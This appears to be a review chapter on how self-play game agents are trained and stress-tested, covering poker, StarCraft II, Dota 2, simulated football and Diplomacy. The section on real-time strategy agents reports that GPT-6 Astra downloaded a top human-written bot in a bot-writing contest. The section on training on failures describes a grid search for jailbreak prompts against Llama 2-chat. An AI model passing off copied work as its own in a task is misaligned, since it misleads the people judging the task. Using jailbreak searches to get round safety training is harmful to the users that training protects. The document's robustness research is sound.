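An equilibrium strategy also protects an agent only in the game it was calculated for. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) trained agents by self-play, then let an attacker remove some of their legal actions, such as raising in poker. The attacker learned which removals did the most damage, and the agents continued training under the restrictions.

In Leduc poker, an agent that had been losing 0.10 chips per hand lost 1.17 when actions disappeared at random and 2.57 when the attacker chose which ones to remove. In the largest version, with 5,531 information sets for the agent, the losses were 0.63 and 3.00. In a Leduc test where random and chosen removals restricted the same number of situations, the agent lost 1.03 chips with random removals and 2.32 with chosen ones, so the attacker's advantage came from which situations it chose rather than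 how many.

Methods designed to approach equilibrium did not prevent the damage. Neural fictitious self-play, one such method, keeps an average of its past strategies, but its tabular version's losses in Leduc still rose from 0.01 to 1.58 chips per hand. Kujur notes that CFR would not directly defend against this either unless it was retrained on the restricted game.

These losses alone do not show that the agent lacks a skill. A player who cannot fold will lose chips however well they play. To separate the effect of the restriction from a lack of skill, researchers would need to compare the agent's result with the best possible result in the restricted game, which they could calculate exactly for small poker games.

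## StarCraft II and Dota 2: precise execution and gaps in strategy

Stratego players take turns, so moving quickly gives neither an advantage. In a real-time video game everyone acts at once, and a player with fast, accurate control can win despite a poor plan. Computers are naturally good at control, so an agent's win rate may be a poor measure of its strategy. This led to a dispute over two earlier systems: DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2. Both beat leading professionals in 2018 or 2019.

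### How self-play narrows an agent's strategies

In StarCraft II, two players collect resources, put up buildings and train armies. Each sees only the areas near their own units, so they must scout to learn what the other is building. Each chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) estimates that an agent has about 10^26 possible actions at each step.

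StarCraft units counter one another much as rock, paper and scissors do. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives the example of three Protoss units, the Void Ray, the Stalker and the Immortal. Suppose an agent training against a copy of itself improves most easily with Stalkers. It then practises less with the other two units, which makes them seem even weaker, and both copies gradually stop using them. The agent then no longer practises against those units, so an older version that still uses them may beat it.

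The agent is unlikely to rediscover an abandoned strategy by chance. If it has only used ground units and then builds aircraft, it will handle them badly and lose, so training makes it less likely to try again.

AlphaStar first learned by imitating people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked players. In self-play, it then received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A penalty kept it close to the imitating network, and in some games it earned extra reward for constructing buildings and units in the same order as a human player.

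In a smaller comparison, the version with all these uses of human data reached an Elo rating of 1,540. A version without human data reached only 149, far below the 418 of the game's easiest built-in opponent, so self-play alone learned very little of the game with that amount of training.

### Main agents and exploiters

The league trained twelve agents at once for 44 days. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The system regularly saved frozen copies of these agents as opponents and had almost 900 by the end.

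The main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to make strong. Vinyals and colleagues had them play 35% of their games against one another's latest versions and 50% against frozen opponents from the whole league. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and any earlier main agents they had forgotten how to beat.

A main exploiter was trained only to beat the current main agents. It resembled the adversaries that beat KataGo, except that its targets kept training and could learn from their losses. An exploiter that won fewer than 20% of its games could practise against older, easier versions of the main agents. Once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reached its time limit, the system saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitating network. It then looked for another weakness.

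League exploiters looked for strategies that would beat every agent in the league, including the frozen copies. The system saved them under a similar rule but reset them only a quarter of the time. DeepMind compares exploiters to a friend who helps a player practise by attacking flaws in the player's game.

The system normally chose frozen opponents by prioritised fictitious self-play, which weights each opponent according to x, the agent's win rate against it. If the weight is (1 − x)², an agent that wins 90%, 50% and 10% of its games against three opponents would play them in about 1%, 23% and 76% of its games. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of similar strength and would give about 21%, 58% and 21%.

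Exploiters did not have to be good all-round players. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. About three million of these cycles included at least one exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents.

### Ratings and worst results

To compare ways of choosing opponents, Vinyals and colleagues used shorter training runs on one map, with Protoss on both sides and no exploiters. They measured each agent's Elo rating against a set of test opponents. They also recorded its lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

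| Choice of opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Plain self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play was 21 rating points behind the best method, a gap small enough to imply a nearly even match. But there was usually at least one earlier version of the agent that it beat less than half the time. The rating didn't show this because it averages over many opponents. Training equally against all past versions led to much less forgetting but gave the lowest rating.

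Adding main exploiters to the mixed method raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Some of this gain may come from familiarity, since 40 of the test opponents came from a full league. In a better check on the main training run, Vinyals and colleagues trained 17 separate agents to follow particular strategies from human play, such as an early attack with cannons, and kept them out of the league. The main agents got better at beating these agents over time, so their improvement was not limited to opponents from the league.

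### AlphaStar's speed and its online ranking

In December 2018 an early AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. Wünsch was not playing his usual race. The agent could see all visible parts of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. The agent also had looser limits on its actions than the later version did. In a later game, Komincz beat a prototype that used a camera.

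Critics argued that these wins might reflect control more than strategy. An agent that manages every unit perfectly in a fight can win with the wrong army, so it has little need to scout or adapt. Vinyals and colleagues accept the general point, writing that earlier StarCraft programs with superhuman abilities were hard to compare with people and that such abilities make some strategies useless.

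DeepMind responded by tightening the limits. The final AlphaStar had to view the game through a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It took about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw and waited 370 milliseconds on average between observations. In its online games as Protoss, it averaged 187 effective actions per minute, compared with 165 for human players. But its peak speed was lower than theirs. It exceeded 503 actions per minute only 0.1% of the time, while human players exceeded 739 equally often.

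These figures count actions but don't measure their accuracy. The limit also allows a short burst of precise commands in a decisive fight. Wünsch, the professional who approved the limits, said AlphaStar's control was excellent but not beyond what a person could in theory achieve. However, he was also a member of the team and an author of the paper.

Vinyals and colleagues also trained versions of AlphaStar with different limits on how fast it could act. Halving the permitted rate barely changed the rating (1,536 instead of 1,540), which is strong evidence that AlphaStar did not depend on acting as fast as the rules allowed. Removing the limit lowered the rating to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents without a limit spent their training refining control instead of learning varied strategies. If so, the critics were partly right about the early version, because speed can replace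 strategy during training as well as in a match.

The final AlphaStar then played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, winning 25 of 30 games as Protoss and 18 of 30 with each of the other races. Its rating with each race was at Grandmaster level, the top league, and higher than 99.8% of ranked players. Its opponents were people using their own strategies on ordinary maps, so an agent that relied on one trick would probably not have done this well.

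However, the opponents did not know who they were playing and could not study AlphaStar over many games. Vinyals and colleagues say the test did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would withstand repeated attempts to exploit it. Komincz said he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses", and Wünsch noticed that it did not always catch everything when he attacked in several places.

The ranking also does not measure scouting separately from other skills. Researchers could test scouting by showing AlphaStar the opponent's buildings and measuring how much its choice of army improved. A large improvement would mean AlphaStar had been missing information it could have gathered.

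### OpenAI Five's shaped reward

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls one hero, who earns gold and experience by killing enemies and uses both to become stronger. Three paths called lanes, lined with defensive towers, connect the two bases. A team wins by destroying the enemy's main building, the Ancient. Games last about 45 minutes, so a reward given only at the end comes roughly 20,000 decisions after the first move.

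*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used a shaped reward instead. The team chose the reward's terms at the start of the project, based on its own knowledge of the game. The main terms are listed below.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Each hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Each hero on the team |
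| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | 5 | Each hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Each hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 | The hero who gains it |
| Gaining 100 experience points | 0.2 | The hero who gains them |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who makes the kill |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |

The negative reward for a kill offsets only part of the large reward for the gold and experience that the kill brings. All the reward terms concern progress towards winning, with none for good conduct.

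A barracks seems to be worth more than the game, but the smaller rewards shrink with time. After T minutes, OpenAI multiplied everything except the reward for winning by

0.6^(T/10)

A barracks was therefore worth 2.16 after 20 minutes and 0.78 after 40, while winning was still worth 5. Without this adjustment, training would have concentrated on the late game, when heroes are powerful and collect rewards quickly. OpenAI also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward to make the rewards zero-sum.

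A further setting, which OpenAI called team spirit, controlled how far heroes shared their rewards. If a hero earns ρ, the team's average is ρ̄ and team spirit is τ, the hero receives

(1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero gains 500 gold, which earns a reward of 3, and the other four gain nothing, so the team's average reward is 0.6. With τ at 0.3, the first hero receives 2.28 and each teammate receives 0.18. With τ at 1, all five receive 0.6. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. Early on, a hero could more easily learn to fight if it received most of the reward for its own actions. Later, it had to learn to give up personal gains when that helped the team.

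The shaped reward made learning much faster but was not essential. In a small experiment where the reward depended only on winning or losing, the agent still learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. It played the opening worse but learned to coordinate fights late in the game.

Berner and colleagues also found evidence that the shaped reward was an imperfect substitute for winning. While looking for a fault, one of them set 128 of the network's parameters to zero, and the altered agent beat the original about 55% of the time. They believe training had never found this improvement because it barely changed the shaped reward.

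### A smaller game and rarely tried objectives

OpenAI Five played with 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes and without several items that let a player control extra units. Hand-written rules controlled what it bought, which abilities it improved and how it used the courier, a unit that carries items to the heroes. These choices are part of a human player's strategy, but we can't tell from OpenAI Five's results whether self-play would have taught them. In a short experiment, training with 80 heroes was about 20% slower in its early stages, so training with more heroes might have been practical, but the version that played professionals was not trained on them.

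Even among the 17 heroes, some were harder for the agent to play than others. It had trouble aiming Earthshaker's Fissure ability and gave the hero a low value, so it tended not to pick Earthshaker when it had the choice.

The agent played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, to limit forgetting. An older version became less likely to appear each time the current agent beat it.

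An agent cannot learn from older opponents about something that none of them tries. One example was attacking Roshan, a powerful monster that guards the Aegis. Early in training, the agent's heroes were too weak to kill Roshan, so every attempt brought losses and the agent learned to stay away. By the time its heroes were strong enough, it no longer tried. OpenAI randomized Roshan's health in each training game, from almost none to the normal amount. Weak heroes could then sometimes kill it and collect the reward, and the agent could go on to learn when the full-strength monster was worth attacking.

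The same problem affected new abilities. When OpenAI gave the agent control of an action that rules had previously handled, the agent sometimes quickly learned never to use it, even though OpenAI tried to phase new actions in gradually. The gradual introduction was meant to protect the agent's overall strategy. An agent uses a new action badly at first, and it would adapt its whole strategy to those mistakes if every game included the action from the start.

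OpenAI also randomised heroes, items and starting strength. At one stage the agents had learned to move as a group of five, fighting anyone they met and leaving the resources in the other lanes. To stop this, OpenAI assigned heroes to lanes and deducted 0.15 points for every second they spent elsewhere. A later comparison showed that the penalty had made little difference. The explanation for Roshan is convincing, but the lane result shows that a sensible remedy may not be what fixed a problem.

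### The International in 2018

On 5 August 2018, OpenAI Five won the first two games of a match against strong players, four of whom had been professionals. The Stanford researcher Andrey Kurenkov said OpenAI had shown that complex coordination and long-term play were possible (Synced, 2018). OpenAI Five lost the third game after the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for it (OpenAI, 2018). That loss is hard to interpret because even perfect play might not have won with those heroes.

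Later that month, OpenAI Five lost both its games at The International, the Dota 2 world championship. The Brazilian team paiN Gaming beat it in about 52 minutes, and a team of Chinese stars beat it in about 46. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game.

PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* (2018) describes the program as strong in team fights and faster than people at reacting to sudden attacks, but weaker at moving around the map and capturing objectives. It roughly matched the human teams in kills but seldom in gold, which is often a better guide to who is winning. The human players also trapped its heroes in places the program could not navigate out of.

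The lengths of the games support this. Berner and colleagues list eight games against strong teams that month. OpenAI Five won three, all in under 25 minutes, and lost five, all after more than 35. They also write that early versions tended to choose large group fights over collecting resources and could not recover once they fell behind. The program probably had trouble with long games, although the opponents surrendered in all three of its wins, which shortened them.

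One possible cause is how heavily training discounted later rewards. OpenAI describes the discount with a horizon H, where a reward t seconds away counts for about e^(−t/H) of its full value. A reward ten minutes away counts for 4% with a horizon of 180 seconds and 49% with a horizon of 840 seconds. OpenAI lengthened the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds over the project. In a separate test, an already skilled agent improved when it continued training with a longer horizon.

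A rule change may also have contributed to the losses. OpenAI Five had previously played with five couriers that enemies could not kill. These couriers kept bringing healing items, so its heroes could attack without going home to recover. At The International, each team had one vulnerable courier, and the program had trained with this rule for only six days. OpenAI blamed the losses on insufficient training, bugs and the program's remaining hand-written rules, not on the courier change. Two games are too few to show which explanation is right.

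### The win over OG and the public matches

OpenAI Five won all twelve of the later matches that Berner and colleagues list. Two of its wins in October 2018 took more than 48 minutes. It could therefore win long games by then, though these were against a different team. OpenAI reports that the final version won 99.9% of its games against the version that had lost at The International.

On 13 April 2019, that final version beat OG, the world champions, 2–0, in games of 38 and 21 minutes. It now concentrated resources on its strongest heroes, as people do, and avoided fights when it was behind. These changes are evidence of better strategy as well as better control. But OG had to choose from 17 heroes instead of the usual 117. In the first game, the program's estimated chance of winning rose from 53% to 65% after OG chose its first hero. Some of the program's advantage may have come from greater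 familiarity than OG had with this smaller version of the game.

OpenAI Five also beat the world champions, OG, without being close to perfect play. OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch with the final settings and about 20% as much computing power as the first. It won more than 98% of its games against the version that beat OG.

Berner and colleagues accepted that one match could not show whether unusual play would defeat the program. OpenAI had learned this in 2017 from an earlier bot for one-on-one games. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* explains that players could beat that bot by buying two particular items at the start, which made them faster than the bot, and using the early advantage to kill it. OpenAI concluded that a program for the full team game would have to cope with strange situations it had never seen.

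From 18 to 21 April 2019, anyone could play against OpenAI Five online. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. But people abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, sometimes as soon as both sides had chosen their heroes. Excluding those, it won 99.0% of the remaining 4,117 games.

Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins, so at least one team won more than once. A team that won repeatedly may have found a tactic the program could not handle, or may simply have been very good. The totals are not enough to tell which, or to identify the tactics that worked. The event does show that most players could not find a reliable weakness in four days. It was a much broader test than the match against OG, but it does not replace testing against a trained adversary.

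### Real-time strategy agents since 2019

More recent work suggests that some games do not need a league. In Generals.io, players expand across a grid and try to capture the enemy's general. *Reinforcement learning · Generals.io* describes an early agent that first learned from human games, because an agent moving at random almost never captured the general and so was rarely rewarded for winning. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka and Schmid later dropped the human games, the shaped reward and the population of opponents, and their agent still reached first place among more than 5,000 players. But Generals.io lacks StarCraft's many unit types, so forgetting may do less harm there.

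*Pluto* plays StarCraft: Brood War, the expansion of the original StarCraft, with a single network that learned all three races by self-play. It records its wins and losses against each opponent and uses them to choose an opening for the next game. This is a simple way to adapt over a series of games, which AlphaStar's anonymous matches did not test. Choosing openings this way does not show how well *Pluto* adapts within a game when scouting reveals something unexpected.

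Kai McPheeters runs a contest that gives language models an hour to write programs that play StarCraft. In October 2026, he called *Pluto* the best StarCraft bot in the world. La Nación's *Pusieron a un bot de GPT-6 Astra a jugar al StarCraft* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, struggled against strong opponents and downloaded one of the best human-written bots. After McPheeters removed the copied code, Astra beat the other high-level bots. Only its match against *Pluto* was still undecided.

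Another agent from October 2026 plays Warcraft III, a strategy game in which players also command heroes. Voss (2026), in *Warcraft III AI Beaten by Self-Play RL on One Desktop*, reports that the Reddit user ToraxXx trained it on one desktop computer without programming any strategies. It won 90% of its games against the hardest built-in opponent, "insane", which sees the whole map and collects resources at twice the normal rate.

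The agent trained through self-play and against the built-in opponent, whose income the system kept adjusting so that the agent won about half the time. The 90% success rate was therefore against an opponent the agent had practised with, although overcoming its double income is still an achievement. The built-in program plans poorly, and the agent may have learned habits that work only against it.

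In StarCraft II, an agent that reliably beats the built-in opponent can still be far below the top level against people. AlphaStar's imitation-only Protoss agent won 96% of its games against the game's "elite" built-in opponent, roughly comparable to the Warcraft result. Against people on Battle.net, it was rated 3,607 and the final Protoss agent 6,275, a gap that would give it almost no chance of beating the final agent. The Warcraft agent could be anywhere in that range or outside it, and games against ranked human players would measure its level.

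## Simulated football: searching for situations a team plays badly

The people who played AlphaStar and OpenAI Five could expose a weakness only by steering a game towards it. In a simulator, researchers can set up an unusual situation directly and see how the agent plays from there. Zhou and Riis did this in Nim, where they could calculate the right move. Nobody can calculate the right move in simulated football, so Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, compared a strong team with other teams that started from the same situations. Their method, MADRID, changes only the starting positions, and the opponent plays its normal game rather than being trained as an adversary. They found positions all over the pitch from which weaker teams did better than TiZero, the leading program.

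### Google Research Football and TiZero

*Google Research Football* (2019) introduced the simulator, an open-source 3D version of the sport that lets researchers define their own starting positions. A full match has eleven players a side and lasts 3,000 steps, or five minutes. At each step a player chooses one of 19 actions, such as running in one of eight directions, sprinting, passing or shooting. The usual rules apply, including offside, which forbids passing to a team-mate who is in the opponents' half and closer to their goal line than both the ball and the second-last opponent. Outcomes are partly random, so the same shot may go in once and miss the next time.

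TiZero (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) learned the full game by self-play, without recorded matches to imitate. It received a reward of 1 for each goal scored and −1 for each goal conceded, so further goals still earned reward when it was already winning. The shaped reward added 0.05 for a successful pass before a goal and 0.0001 for every step in possession, and deducted 0.001 when players bunched together or left the pitch. One network controlled all ten outfield players, and simple rules controlled the goalkeeper.

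A team that moves at random almost never scores in a full match. Lin and colleagues therefore began TiZero's 45-day training with the ball and players close to a weak opponent's goal, then moved them back and strengthened the opponent over ten levels. TiZero then played full matches, 80% of them against its most recent saved copy and 20% against older ones. Once it won 80% of these matches, it played the whole pool of saved copies, facing those that were hardest to beat most often, as in AlphaStar's league.

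TiZero had a large lead in a comparison with six other programs, winning 85% of its matches and losing 6.5%. It averaged 19.2 passes a match, while the next highest figure was 11.5. In October 2022 it ranked first on JiDi, a public competition site, with a win rate of 95.8%. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) points out that researchers lacked standard settings and measures for the multi-player game, which makes results from different studies hard to compare.

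### How MADRID searches

MADRID uses quality-diversity search, a type of evolutionary algorithm that looks for many different good solutions instead of a single best one. Here a solution is an arrangement of the ball and the 20 outfield players, and it is good if TiZero plays badly from it.

The search divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball is. It keeps a separate grid of these cells for each of 51 reference policies, the teams it compares with TiZero. Of these, 48 are versions of TiZero saved during its training, and three are the simulator's built-in easy, medium and hard teams. The search then works as follows:

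1. It fills some of the cells with random arrangements.
2. It picks a saved arrangement, along with the reference policy for that grid.
3. It moves the players and the ball by small random amounts.
4. It plays out the new arrangement and calculates how much worse TiZero does than the reference.
5. It finds the cell for the new ball position and saves the arrangement if the cell is empty or the new one is worse for TiZero than the one already there.

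Steps 2 to 5 repeat thousands of times. An arrangement with the ball in midfield competes only with others that have the ball in the same part of midfield. Without the cells, the search could end up with hundreds of near-copies of one bad position in front of goal.

### Regret against a reference policy

In general, regret is the difference between the best possible result and the result an agent gets. Nobody knows the best possible result in football, so Samvelyan's team used the reference policy's result instead:

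regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

V(A, B) is team A's average result against team B from a given arrangement. A goal for A counts as 1, a goal for B as −1, and no goal as 0. Play stops at the first goal or after 128 steps, about 13 seconds of a five-minute match. Because chance affects the result, the search averages four attempts. TiZero is the opponent in both terms, so the formula shows whether the reference team would have done better than TiZero in TiZero's place.

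The following example uses invented numbers. The altered arrangement differs from the original only in the position of one defender.

| | Original arrangement | Altered arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Reference against TiZero, four attempts | 3 scored, 0 conceded | 3 scored, 0 conceded |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| TiZero against TiZero, four attempts | 1 scored, 1 conceded | 0 scored, 1 conceded |
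| Average | 0 | −0.25 |
| Regret | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The ball has not moved, so both arrangements belong in the same cell and the altered one replaces the original. Counting the goals TiZero concedes would work less well than measuring regret, because it would also pick out situations where any team would concede, such as when the ball starts a metre from TiZero's goal with an attacker next to it. The reference does no better than TiZero there, so the regret is about 0 and the search moves to other situations.

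### The errors

Samvelyan and colleagues watched the arrangements with the highest regret and described eleven kinds of error. Five concern finishing. TiZero shot from narrow angles, shot while sprinting, hesitated until the goalkeeper took the ball, failed to chase balls it could have reached first, and kept the ball when a team-mate had a better chance. The built-in teams, even the easy one, consistently passed in that last situation. TiZero's high number of passes per match did not reveal this problem. The reward does not explain it, because TiZero lost a possible point with every missed chance.

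In other arrangements TiZero shot into its own goal, or the player with the ball ran up and down in the same place. Sometimes almost the whole team ran back to defend while the ball was near the opponents' goal, leaving one attacker without support.

TiZero also often passed to team-mates who were clearly offside. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that it lacks a deep understanding of the rule. But Lin and colleagues had shown its defenders moving up together to trap an attacker offside, and its forwards timing their runs to stay onside. Its network also received inputs that marked team-mates who might be offside. TiZero could evidently use the rule in ordinary play, but not reliably in unfamiliar positions. Similarly, KataGo had an input for moves that superko forbids and still made mistakes involving them.

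The two remaining errors were in defence. In one, defenders ran along a poor line and left an attacker room to shoot. In the other, three defenders failed to stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball and scored. TiZero's own players always sprint, so its defenders probably met few slow attackers in games against recent copies. One would expect self-play to leave this kind of gap, but nobody has checked TiZero's training games to confirm it.

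### How often TiZero did worse

In about 90% of the arrangements that MADRID produced, a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero. In about 70%, the reference team scored against TiZero within the 128 steps. The search selected these positions because TiZero played them badly, so the figures are not error rates for ordinary matches. Samvelyan and colleagues report that hesitating before a shot was the most common error in comparisons with the built-in teams, but they do not count how often each kind of error occurred.

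They also ran two simpler searches. One tried random arrangements and saved none of them. Its average regret was slightly below 0, so TiZero did a little better than the reference teams from a typical random position. The other used the same grid as MADRID but filled it with new random arrangements instead of altering saved ones. It almost kept pace with MADRID at first, then fell behind. Bad positions therefore tend to have other bad positions near them, so making small changes to a known one is a good way to find more.

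Some of the measured regret may be luck. Suppose the reference and TiZero each score half the time from some arrangement and never concede, so the true regret is 0. The chance that the reference scores in all four attempts and TiZero in none is 1/16 × 1/16, or 1 in 256. In a search that tries thousands of arrangements, this will happen repeatedly, and each time the search will record a regret of 1 and save the arrangement. The simpler grid search would benefit from the same luck, so luck alone probably does not explain MADRID's lead over it.

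Another reason to suspect luck is that regret was highest when the reference was a version of TiZero from late in training, which should play much like the finished team. One such comparison gave 1.75 out of a possible 2. The late versions may really handle these positions better, but confirming this would require replaying the saved arrangements many more times, which Samvelyan and colleagues do not report doing. The errors visible on video, such as passes to offside players, are more convincing than the averages.

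### What the search can miss

Measuring regret against a reference team can expose a weakness only where the reference plays better. If every reference team defends corners as badly as TiZero, the regret is 0 and the search finds nothing wrong. This limitation is serious here because 48 of the 51 references came from TiZero's own training. A similar search on KataGo, with older versions of KataGo as references, could easily have missed the ring weakness if those versions all misjudged rings in the same way. Better references were available in principle. WeKick, for example, was trained separately and won a 2020 contest with more than 1,000 entrants.

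The episodes are also too short to reveal some errors. Thirteen seconds is enough to show a bad shot, but not whether a team tires itself out by sprinting for a whole match.

Some of the positions MADRID tests may not matter in real matches, because it scatters players across the pitch in arrangements that good teams might never end up in. KataGo's adversary reached its winning positions through legal moves, but a football opponent cannot choose where TiZero's players stand. TiZero's network also keeps a memory of earlier play, and it starts these tests without one.

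Some errors depend more on the arrangement than others. Passing to an offside player may be rare in matches if TiZero's forwards normally stay onside. But any opponent can walk with the ball, so TiZero could concede goals in ordinary games because of its failure against slow attackers. Researchers could test this by programming a team to walk. For the other errors, they could count how often similar positions occur in recorded matches, a figure Samvelyan and colleagues do not report.

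### Later searches

In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) applied a similar idea to simulated agents that drive, park or walk. Their search looks for situations that are likely to cause a failure and different from those already found. It found up to 83% more distinct failures in driving and 40% more in parking than an earlier tool that looked only for failures. This supports MADRID's emphasis on variety, since a long list of failures may contain the same one many times.

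Other researchers have objected that MADRID changes only one side of the contest. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2025) searches for strategies for both sides in turn, so that each new set has to beat the best of the previous one. This produced stronger but less varied strategies than a one-sided search. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) chooses the opponents for each round through a tournament, which improved both strength and variety in tests on Pong and two chasing games. Searching both sides is useful for exploring a game, but a developer who wants to know what one finished agent does badly still has to hold that agent fixed.

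### Training on the failures

Samvelyan and colleagues left retraining TiZero on the discovered positions to future work. Mikayel Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, also describes the search but reports no retraining. It is therefore unknown whether retraining would fix these errors in general or only in the specific positions in the grid.

The thesis does include two related experiments. One, MAESTRO, looks for high-regret combinations of situation and opponent while the agent is still learning. Its agents played laser tag in mazes and raced cars, and they beat rivals trained only on the map or track used for the test. This is good evidence that high-regret situations are useful for training, but MAESTRO trained new agents rather than repairing a finished one.

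The other experiment did repair a finished system, though not one trained by self-play. It used a grid like MADRID's to find prompts that led Llama 2-chat 7B, a language model from Meta, to give unsafe answers. After the model was trained further on safe refusals to 1,200 of these prompts, the share of 300 other prompts that drew unsafe answers fell from 92% to 0.3%. A new search against the retrained model still reached a success rate of 39%. As with KataGo, training on known failures worked well against similar ones but less well against a new search. TiZero might be harder to repair, because a language model can refuse every unsafe request, while a football team needs a different skill to fix each kind of error.

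*CounterPlay* (2026) avoids the problem of unrealistic positions by taking them from the agent's own failures. It trains simulated drivers by self-play, saves the state of the simulator at regular intervals, and restarts from a point shortly before something went wrong. Each saved state includes the agents' memories, so they can continue as if nothing had happened. To choose the restart point, the method sets a threshold for the value network's estimate:

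threshold = V_max − ρ(V_max − V_f)

V_max is the highest estimate in the period before the failure, V_f is the estimate at the failure, and ρ is a setting between 0 and 1. With invented values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.25, the threshold is 0.7, and the driver restarts from the last saved state with an estimate of at least 0.7. The network's estimate was still high at that point, so a different decision may prevent the failure. The method depends on the estimate falling before it is too late to act. KataGo's estimate often fell too late to save its ring, and in those games a restart chosen this way would not have helped.

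## Diplomacy: winning without persuading

The agents described so far each faced one opponent or one opposing team. In Diplomacy, a player has six rivals and needs help from some of them. Meta's researchers trained an agent, DORA, by self-play. It beat top human players in a two-player version of the game but did poorly in the full game against six agents that had learned from human play. The researchers then built Cicero, which stayed close to human play, negotiated in English and did very well in an online league. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) later measured Cicero's skills separately. Cicero won most of its games, but its attempts to persuade people succeeded only about half as often as people's attempts to persuade each other.

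### Seven powers and no binding agreements

Diplomacy is a game without dice, played on a map of Europe before the First World War. Each player runs one of seven powers, such as France or Turkey, and starts with three or four units (armies and fleets). The map has 34 supply centres, each of which supports one unit, and a player who holds 18 of them wins outright.

On a normal turn, players talk privately in pairs, then all submit their orders at the same time. A unit can hold, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including another player's. Fleets can also carry armies across water. An attack normally needs more support than the defence, and equal support leaves both sides where they were. Players therefore struggle to advance alone, but no agreement is binding, and an ally who promises support can attack instead.

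Most games end without an outright winner. Researchers often score these games by dividing the square of each player's number of centres by the sum of all the players' squares. A player with 10 centres gets 100/196, or 51%, if the other six hold four each. Seven equally good players average 1/7 each, or 14.3%. Researchers also study a "no-press" version, in which players cannot talk and can signal only through their moves.

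### DORA with two players and with seven

A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders in a single turn. DORA, which Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) describe in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, uses a policy network to propose 50 combinations for each player. It then calculates an approximate equilibrium among them by regret minimization, as poker programs do, using a value network to evaluate the resulting positions. DORA also tries changing the orders of a few neighbouring units and adds the best new combination to the candidates if it improves the result. Both networks start from random weights and learn from these calculations, without any human games.

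In the two-player version, France against Austria, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. Corrected for luck, its score was 78%. Like KataGo, DORA was superhuman but highly exploitable. An adversary trained against the frozen program won 90.5% of its games.

In the seven-player game without talking, one agent played against six copies of another. SearchBot was an earlier program that had learned from human games and looked one turn ahead. The researchers also trained an agent that started from human games and then improved through self-play. The table gives the single agent's average score, which would be 14.3% if all seven players did equally well.

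| Single agent | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-started agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | 3.2% and 7.5%, between separate runs | 2.2% |
| Human-started agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

The two separate runs of DORA are better evidence of clashing conventions than its 11.0%, which could just mean that DORA was a weaker player than SearchBot. If one run had produced a stronger agent, that agent should have scored above 14.3% against six copies of the other, but each did badly against the other. DORA scored 22.8% against six copies of DipNet, a weaker program that only imitated people, so it could still outplay some human-like opponents.

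### Why an equilibrium does not protect a player among seven

An equilibrium strategy is safe in a two-player zero-sum game because an opponent who deviates from the equilibrium cannot gain, and so cannot hurt a player who keeps to it. With three or more players, one player's deviation can help a second at the expense of a third.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each point at one of the others. If two of them point at each other, they gain a point each and the third loses two. Otherwise nobody scores. In one equilibrium, Ann and Ben point at each other while Cara points at Ann, because nobody can gain by changing alone. In another, Ann and Cara point at each other while Ben points at Ann. Suppose Cara learned the game in a group where she and Ben always pair up, then joins a table where Ann and Ben always do. She points at Ben, as she learned to, and loses two points every time, which more practice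 with her old group would not have prevented.

Diplomacy has many such choices. Two allies may agree to attack a neighbour, but they must still decide who attacks and who supports. A support order has no effect unless it matches the attack exactly. Each arrangement can be an equilibrium, and self-play may settle on any of them.

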